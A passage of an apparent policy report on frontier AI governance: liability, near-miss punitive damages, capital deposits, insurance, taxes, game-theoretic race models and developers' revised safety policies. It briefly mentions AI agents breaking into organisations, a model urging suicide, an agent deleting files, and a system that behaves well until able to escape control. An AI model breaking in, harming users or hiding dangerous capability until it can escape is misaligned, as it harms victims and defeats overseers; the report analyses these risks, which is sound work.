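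The victim must also prove negligence by a company that understands its technology far better than any court does. Many of the outside experts who could testify used to work for the developers, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose they still hold shares in those companies. He suggests that a clear malfunction, such as a model urging a user to commit suicide, should be enough evidence of negligence to put the case before a jury.

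Negligence law covers purely financial and emotional injuries only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's online database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend heavily on investigation and defence. Tort law would currently offer the owner no compensation. Some of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 are in a similar position.

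Liability may also be hard to assign when one company trains the model, another adapts it, a third builds it into a product and a user gives it instructions, because each can blame the next. American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. California, however, has barred defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

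The first lawsuits have avoided some of these difficulties because they mostly concern a chatbot's own users. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. After the worst harms, a lawsuit may be impossible because the court, the defendant or the plaintiff no longer exists.

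Liability may even make danger harder to find. A lawyer who feared lawsuits might have advised Anthropic not to search its old test records for intrusions. Ramakrishnan finds this effect especially worrying for AI because society depends on developers to discover what their systems can do.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* addresses harms for which damages could not be collected afterwards. It proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for small accidents that could have been catastrophes.

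The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, none of which any court could collect. The expected harm is $100 million. The same flaw in the model also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a minor break-in that costs a stranger $5 million. The right punitive award is

expected uncollectable harm ÷ probability of the near miss,

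which is $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion. When it releases the model, the developer then faces an expected penalty of $100 million for the catastrophe, the same as if it could be made to pay for one.

Under the same formula, the proposal fails when near misses are too rare. If the near miss were as rare as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $1 trillion and the firm would be judgment-proof again. A firm with $100 billion could pay the right award only if near misses were at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil concedes that his scheme deters large disasters only when smaller, more likely incidents are associated with them. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control would produce no such incidents.

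A developer might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. It could, for example, disconnect its test computers from the internet, which would stop break-ins during tests but leave the model just as dangerous after release. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore make the size of the award depend heavily on how much the precautions against that kind of accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. This is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster and how much each precaution would have changed it. Awards of billions of dollars would also give developers a much stronger reason to hide near misses. Ramakrishnan's suggestion of extra damages for harms that a developer failed to investigate or disclose would help counter that.

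### Capital posted in advance

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes collecting the money even earlier, before a developer deploys a powerful system. The developer would place capital with an independent custodian and get it back once the system had proved safe. If the developer deployed the system without an independent safety certificate, it would lose the money whether or not anything went wrong. Because the custodian would already hold the money, collecting it would not depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe to sue, or on the developer being able to pay afterwards.

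Tan's model has two developers, and a disaster costs each of them D. If π is the probability that the system is safe, V the value of winning and I the cost of deploying, a planner who counts both developers' losses would deploy only when

πV > I + 2(1 − π)D.

A developer that fears being beaten deploys as soon as πV > I. It ignores D because it would suffer as much from its rival's disaster as from its own. If the developer loses its deposit with probability 1 − π, the deposit must be 2D to make the developer behave like the planner. Tan admits that this is impossible when D is the cost of global ruin, since the deposit would exceed the balance sheet of any company or government. He recommends the scheme mainly for disasters that people would survive, and notes that even a smaller deposit makes developers wait longer.

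Tan's description of the scheme is more promising than his equation. If a developer loses its deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate, that loss is certain, so a deposit of 2(1 − π)D would be enough. With D at $1 trillion and a 1% chance of disaster, the developer would have to post $20 billion instead of $2 trillion.

Tan himself also notes that if the winner of a race takes everything, a developer may consider dominance worth the lost deposit. The reliance on a certifier is at least as serious a weakness, because the scheme depends on someone being able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Deposits would also exclude small companies. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset requirements can keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate, and a careful newcomer with little money would be one of them.

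### Insurance

Insurance turns a rare, ruinous loss into a regular bill. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $1 trillion accident and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. Cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the premium from $1 billion to $100 million, so the firm would willingly spend another $230 million on safety to save $900 million. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes this happening with commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, where owners facing higher premiums installed new roofs to get better rates.

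The firms that most need the discipline of insurance have the least reason to buy it. A person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage would spend 70% of the premium for full cover on losses he would never have had to pay himself. Shavell shows that a firm that cares only about its average profit will buy no cover if its assets are less than the harm it could do. The law would therefore have to make insurance compulsory. Under a framework that Weil presented at Harvard College (2026), developers must carry more cover as the dangerous capabilities of their models increase.

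Compulsory insurance can make firms less careful if insurers can't see how careful they are. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has a particular safety device much more easily than it can check how well the plant trains its operators. If better training doesn't lower the premium, an insured company has less reason to provide it. Care in AI development seems more like training than like a safety device, because much of it consists of judgments about when to stop testing or whether to believe a worrying result.

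Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are no past claims for an AI catastrophe. They also rely on losses being independent, so that premiums from many policyholders cover the losses of a few. Tomei and colleagues point out that thousands of businesses build on the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. An insurer that can neither estimate a loss nor spread it will usually exclude it from coverage, as insurers have long done with war.

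By 2026, insurers were covering some AI risks and excluding others. Munich Re and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London sell policies against the failure of particular AI products. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Catastrophe bonds could raise more money from investors, who lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. But insurance against a faulty product mostly protects the product's buyer or seller, and no insurer offers anything near $1 trillion of cover for harm to strangers.

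The United States dealt with a similar gap in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so the government promised another $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million. Today each large reactor has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of all large reactors would contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operator's insurance also covers its suppliers, so victims do not have to work out which company to sue.

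The Act guarantees victims some money and gives every operator a reason to worry about carelessness at other operators, but it does much less to make an operator pay for the harm it might cause. Above the cap, the law shields the industry from liability, and even below it, most of the money comes from insurers and other operators. Federal licensing and inspection therefore have to provide much of the safety. An AI version of the Act that copied the cap without the inspections would subsidize risk-taking.

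### Auditors and investors

Independent audits would give insurers, customers and courts some of the information they lack. Tomei and colleagues see audits as a compromise between secrecy and full publication, because an auditor can check a system without revealing its design to competitors. They also discuss a proposal for private regulators that compete to sell oversight. However, the organisations that currently test frontier models depend on developers for access, so they have a reason not to offend those developers.

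Investors can demand safety before they hand over money. Tomei and colleagues value an investment as

expected return − λ × variability of the return,

where λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. A chance of ruinous lawsuits lowers the first term and raises the variability. But the expected return is the investor's own, and the authors note that it leaves out externalities unless somebody adds them. Due diligence by investors therefore passes on the pressure from courts and customers, but creates little where those are absent. It also weakens when enthusiasm for AI makes investors care less about risk.

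### Taxing the risk

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. For the firm in the worked example, the ideal tax would be $990 billion × p(x), the expected harm to outsiders. The firm would owe $9.9 billion if it left a risk of 1%, but only $99 million if it reduced the risk to 0.01%. In theory, this solves the judgment-proof problem. The firm would choose to spend $691 million on safety even if it had only $100 billion, because it would be paying for the expected harm in advance rather than for the accident itself.

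No tax authority can observe p(x), and what it can observe is a poor substitute. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers taxes on electricity, corporate income and AI services, among others, and cites proposals to tax computing power and tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Taxes like these reduce AI activity, but a careful developer pays as much as a reckless one with the same computers. The firm in the worked example would still spend only $230 million on safety. To encourage care, the tax would need discounts for precautions that work, and the authority would face the same problem as the insurer.

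The tax rate is also hard to set because there is no record of accidents from which to estimate the risk. An official who believes the risk is 1% would charge a hundred times as much as one who believes it is 0.01%. A tax that is too low leaves the danger in place, while one that is too high prevents useful work. A high tax may also drive work abroad, since Faivre and Cen expect companies to look for the jurisdictions with the lowest taxes.

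Taxes suit the more ordinary costs of AI better. Utilities already measure how much electricity and water a data centre uses, although Faivre and Cen note that it is harder to tell how much of it is for AI. They report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. His tax would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would not make any model safer, because a company's bill would not depend on its precautions.

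### Who would have to act

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI and should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan replies that liability alone gives too little protection against harms that would bankrupt the developer, and that outsiders need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Yet Weil's plan also needs the state to change the law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also by Weil, says that current American law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Many of the objections to his plan concern whether these changes are politically possible.

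Judges could make some of these changes, such as treating a clear malfunction as evidence of negligence, but they would have to wait for an injured person to bring the right case, and a later statute could overrule them. Compulsory insurance, deposits and taxes need legislation. Faivre and Cen see one advantage for taxes in the United States, where a budget procedure lets the Senate pass them by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Developers can buy insurance, hire auditors and offer warranties without anyone's permission, but nearly every remedy that would bind an unwilling developer needs a legislature or a court.

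## Does competition between developers raise the risk?

Companies tend to spend too little on safety even when they have no rivals. When they do have rivals, they must also consider what they would lose by finishing second. If being first is worth enough, each company accepts more risk than it would alone.

Most of the evidence on AI races comes from mathematical models, with a little from experiments. In most of the models, competition makes a catastrophe more likely, but the size of the effect varies, and in one, two selfish rivals can slow down together. For ordinary product faults, competition may well make AI safer.

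### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

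A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes the rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It has two options:

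- If it overtakes, it gets a working AI with probability s − D, so overtaking is worth s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower.

Overtaking is better when s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e. A leader that takes more care than D/e will therefore lose the race, so the most safety it can afford is

s = min(1, D/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With the same lead and e = 0.4, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If the leader tried a level of 0.6 when e = 0.4, the follower could win with a level of 0.4, which would be worth 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.36 for letting the leader win. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

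In this model, both teams understand the danger perfectly, and neither would gain from a disaster. The high risk comes entirely from the small lead and the teams' dislike of losing.

### More teams and more information

To find the average outcome, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows the results of their formulas for e = 1 and µ = 2.

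| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When capabilities are public, the top two of five teams are likely to be closer together than two teams on their own, so the leader has less room to take precautions without losing its lead. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

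Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information also tends to increase the risk. Knowing that a race is close gives a team a reason to gamble, and a team with no information can't tell whether the race is close.

Neither result holds in every case. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, two teams run a 56% risk if each knows only its own capability, but a 42% risk if each also knows the other's. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% if each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

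In the model, safety is purely a handicap. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that systems need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. If so, the trade-off begins only after a team has taken the precautions its product needs anyway. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level just once, whereas real developers can speed up or slow down as they watch each other.

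### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background, but more slowly than a firm at full speed, and sets the level of capability below which AI is safe. Once the more capable firm passes that level, a disaster could happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

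Suppose two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year. Safety advances at 60% of full speed, so if both firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by 6% a year with no danger. Racing therefore gains them 4 percentage points of growth, and both are better off keeping pace if racing carries more than a 4% annual risk of disaster. (These numbers are illustrative.) The general condition is

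λ > (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the average hazard from racing, suitably weighted over time, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is the growth rate of profits when both firms race.

Each firm might still try to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that what happens depends on how dangerous racing is:

- **Low hazard:** the firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown.
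- **Intermediate hazard:** the firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. If its rival is going to race anyway, a firm that pauses loses ground without preventing the danger.
- **High hazard:** the firms can keep pace with safety, and racing regardless of the situation is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a clear lead can reduce the danger by pausing, because it alone determines how far AI has outrun safety.

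Even when the firms are pacing themselves, one that falls behind develops at full speed until it draws level. The leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. But if the two firms are level and already far above the threshold, they may keep racing, because a pause would leave them exposed to the existing danger for a long time while safety research caught up. Firms that wait too long to slow down may therefore find it no longer worthwhile.

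Faster safety research and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain, while hidden capabilities make it harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. If that delay is six months, a firm that breaks a pause can build a six-month lead before its rival reacts, and a longer delay makes cheating more attractive.

This seems to contradict the finding that information increases risk. The difference is that in the 2013 model a team makes one choice, so it can use information about a rival only to decide whether to gamble. In the 2026 model a firm can answer a rival's sprint with its own, and the rival knows this. Developers make decisions continually, so the 2026 model is probably the better guide to openness between them, although it covers only two firms.

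Even successful cooperation between the firms might not protect everyone else. In the example above, if the annual risk of disaster were 3%, both firms would make more money by racing, and the public would face that risk even though the firms had ignored the harm a disaster would do to the public.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure why competing developers hurry. His model has three developers and covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time, so in his main case each month of delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

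Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a developer will accept it, and calls this the hurdle. A hurdle of 1% means that the delay must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.01, which is about one percentage point of probability when the risk is small.

The first is ordinary discounting, because a dollar next month is worth less than a dollar today. Gan assumes a rate r of 0.25% a month.

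The second is an externality between the developers. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would ruin all three, but a developer that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger. It bears all the losses from its delay, so the delay must be three times as effective to be worthwhile. This adds another 0.50%.

Developers also compete for commercial leadership. Gan assumes that winning this contest is worth half of the industry's value, and that each month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. At that rate, a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would have a 55% chance of winning.

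| Reason to hurry | Formula | Size, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total | | about 8.3% |

Here N is the number of developers, κ is the effect of a month's head start (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). If one rule slowed all three developers equally, none would lose its place, and they would jointly accept a month's delay for only 0.25%. They would then accept 69 months of delay over the period instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

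The contest makes up most of the hurdle, but its share of the risk depends on whether it is removed before or after the externality. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Because the two forces multiply each other, neither share is uniquely correct, and their average is 65%.

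These figures also depend on the assumptions behind them. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that developers in the model would devote half of their computing power to research. The 7.5% is therefore the amount of competition needed to explain why developers would go that fast if they knew they faced that much danger, not a measurement of how competitive AI is. A developer that believed the danger was small would need much less competition to go that fast. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and below a risk of about 12% his method of fitting κ no longer works.

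Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the hurdle at 8.3% and doesn't slow the race. Audits could still help by increasing safety work. If every developer devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But developers would race faster in response to the lower danger. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

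Restraint by one developer also reduces the risk less than a common rule would. If one of the three slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under a common rule.

In Gan's model, developers slow down fully if they all publish their capability research immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. Gan warns that real developers publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would also read what they publish. The danger in his model is AI escaping human control, so the model leaves out criminals who might use the published methods.

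### Fewer companies or a longer lead?

Gan's calculations suggest that the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at any given pace stays the same as developers join. If each newcomer instead adds a danger of its own, each developer may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

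*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption about resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work.) In Gan's model each new developer brings its own computers, while here firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

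Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose AGI carries a 30% risk of a disaster that would cost every firm $100 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $40 billion. Building it is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −$2 billion to the winner, so a firm on its own would not bother. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $30 billion. A firm that joins and has an even chance of winning expects to lose only $16 billion. Even if its entry raised the risk of disaster to 40%, it would expect to lose $28 billion and would still join. (The numbers are illustrative.)

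According to an account of the paper by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of its authors work, this could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to match rivals. But other motives would produce the same behaviour.

In this model, giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. More computing power makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded industry, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only two or three firms were competing.

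The number of firms is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a race is. Under the formula min(1, D/e), a leader with a lead (D) of 0.5 and an aversion (e) of 0.5 chooses complete safety however many rivals it has, while two firms that are almost level choose hardly any. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but the formula implies that a merger between the second- and third-placed teams could increase the risk if it brought them level with the leader.

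### Unsafe choices in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, in 172 pairs, who played rival technology companies. In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

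| | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner risked a setback that would wipe out all his earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which he had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

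The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

The payoffs help explain why people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round game, each gets 9 + 50 = 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the race and gets 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 points, with a 10% risk of losing them, for an average of about 99. Choosing Unsafe every round averages only 12 points, so the high maximum risk discourages constant Unsafe choices but still leaves a large reward for making one.

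The rival's behaviour was the best predictor of a player's choices. If the two were level and the player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first choice of the game. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimates suggest that being further ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

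Fernández Domingos and Han point out that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and that the patterns do not prove cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have behaved more safely without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not test whether people endanger others to win, which is the main worry about AI developers.

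Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models as players and added races with three to five competitors. In initial checks of whether the models understood the game, those that could recite the rules often lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected winnings. Rewording the game could also change how they played. The effect of adding competitors differed from model to model. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about using language models to simulate people than as evidence about races.

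Developers also differ from people playing a short online game. A company's decision to release a model may take months and involve engineers, lawyers and a board, and the company has a reputation to protect. The finding most likely to apply to developers is that people copy a rival's unsafe choices, because similar copying is common in other experiments with repeated games, as Fernández Domingos and Han note. Even so, the size of the effect in the experiment is weak evidence of its size in an AI company.

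### Competing on trust

Competition can also make products safer because dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from business customers, and its AI agent sometimes deletes their files. If 20% of the customers would leave because of this, the developer should be willing to spend up to $200 million a year to fix it. A monopolist with the same revenue that would lose only 2% of its customers should spend no more than $20 million.

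*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI developers. It argues that because safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, fierce competition should encourage developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. The paper does not extend this optimism to catastrophes. Preventing them might serve a company's long-term interests, but the race for market dominance forces it to focus on the short term. As evidence, the paper cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

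Another argument against the race models is that a disaster would ruin the developers as well, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. The standard reply, from Tan's model, is that holding back does not protect a developer from a rival's disaster. But this assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when one developer holds back, its rival may too, and then the shared danger encourages restraint.

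The disagreement is partly about which game the developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose two firms get 10 each if both go slowly and 6 each if both race, while a firm that races alone gets 12 and leaves its rival with 2. Both firms will then race. Now suppose racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 8. A firm that expects its rival to go slowly will do the same, because 10 is better than 8, and will race only if it expects its rival to race.

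In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, the firms need an enforceable rule. In the second, it may be enough for each firm to see what the other is doing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, rejects the first description. Grace (2023) says the comparison with an arms race depends on several facts, such as how much slower progress improves safety and how far one developer's safety work protects everyone. She suggests that going slowly might be best even for a developer acting alone.

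In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to cut safety to very low levels because all of them would prefer some other arrangement, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research. But a company has to trust its rivals to keep such a bargain, especially if it loses the draw.

Developers' beliefs about the danger may matter more than the true danger. A company that thinks racing carries little risk fits Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard case and will race even against a cautious rival. The argument from shared disaster is therefore most convincing for companies that already take the disaster seriously.

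### If only one company were left

Without competition there would be no race, but a sole developer would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders. A monopoly would also create new dangers. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that competitive pressure worsens every type of AI risk, but they also list the concentration of power in a few hands as a risk in itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses the fear that a company with a decisive lead in AI could turn its economic dominance into political control. A country might then have a safer AI model but no effective way to restrain the company that owns it.

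Outsiders also learn from comparing companies. If there were only one company, a court could not compare the developer's precautions with anyone else's. The developer would also have no rival's disclosures to prompt it to review its own work, as OpenAI's disclosures prompted Anthropic to review its old tests.

Some proposals are meant to reduce the pressure to race without creating a monopoly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer could sometimes help. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that put safety before speed could also encourage private companies to be more careful. Such a project would add a competitor to the race, so the benefit depends on the project staying cautious even when it falls behind.

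Gan's common limit on speed would keep several companies in business. But competitors that agree to develop their products more slowly may break competition law. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Each company would still gain by secretly exceeding the limit, so somebody would have to check how much computing power it was using for research.

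## What have developers done when safety cost them time or money?

If competition erodes safety, we would expect developers to spend less time testing each model and to weaken their safety promises as rivals catch up. There were signs of both at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and early 2026. But later in 2026, both companies paused some of their work to their own disadvantage, which the simplest race models do not predict.

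### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish voluntary policies that describe the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic said this commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

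Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blamed a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all developers were careful, but a developer that is careful alone achieves little. Anthropic wrote that if one developer stopped to add safeguards and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

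The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic makes promises that depend on competitors. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

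| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
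| A competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the first case, the promise to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

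Neither promise to delay applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Suppose three developers are level, and two publish convincing evidence of safety while the third publishes nothing. Anthropic would have no lead and no evidence about the third developer, so its promises would not require it to wait. Race models suggest this is one of the most dangerous situations.

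Anthropic has a reasonable defence. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives false reassurance, and a promise to match careful rivals may encourage them to be careful. The new policy also requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

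But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It weakened its promise before it was forced to choose, because it expected competition to make the promise costly. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic's update log, 2026), but outsiders cannot rely on that freedom as they could on a commitment.

A year earlier, OpenAI had added a clause about competitors to its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more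 protective".

The clause makes sense for a single release. If 95 out of 100 would-be attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguard can stop at most five. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release can lower standards across the industry, and each developer can truthfully say that it added little to the danger. The requirement to announce any change is the most useful of OpenAI's conditions because outsiders can then check whether OpenAI has used the clause.

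### Shorter tests

The Decoder noted that the 2025 framework appeared shortly after press reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests, which let it release products faster.

A company may learn just as much from a shorter review if automated tests can cover in a day what took a team a month. But automated tests suit known dangers better than unexpected behaviour, which people may need weeks to find. The reports show that OpenAI moved faster, but not how many problems it missed as a result or how much of the change was due to competition.

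OpenAI's safety staffing is also disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

### What the companies stopped in 2026

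OpenAI's first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face in July, and several more interruptions followed at both companies. They covered different kinds of work, and most lasted only days or weeks.

| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI restored work piece by piece; much of it was still paused in mid-August |
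| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The attack, and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities | Two weeks; OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28 |
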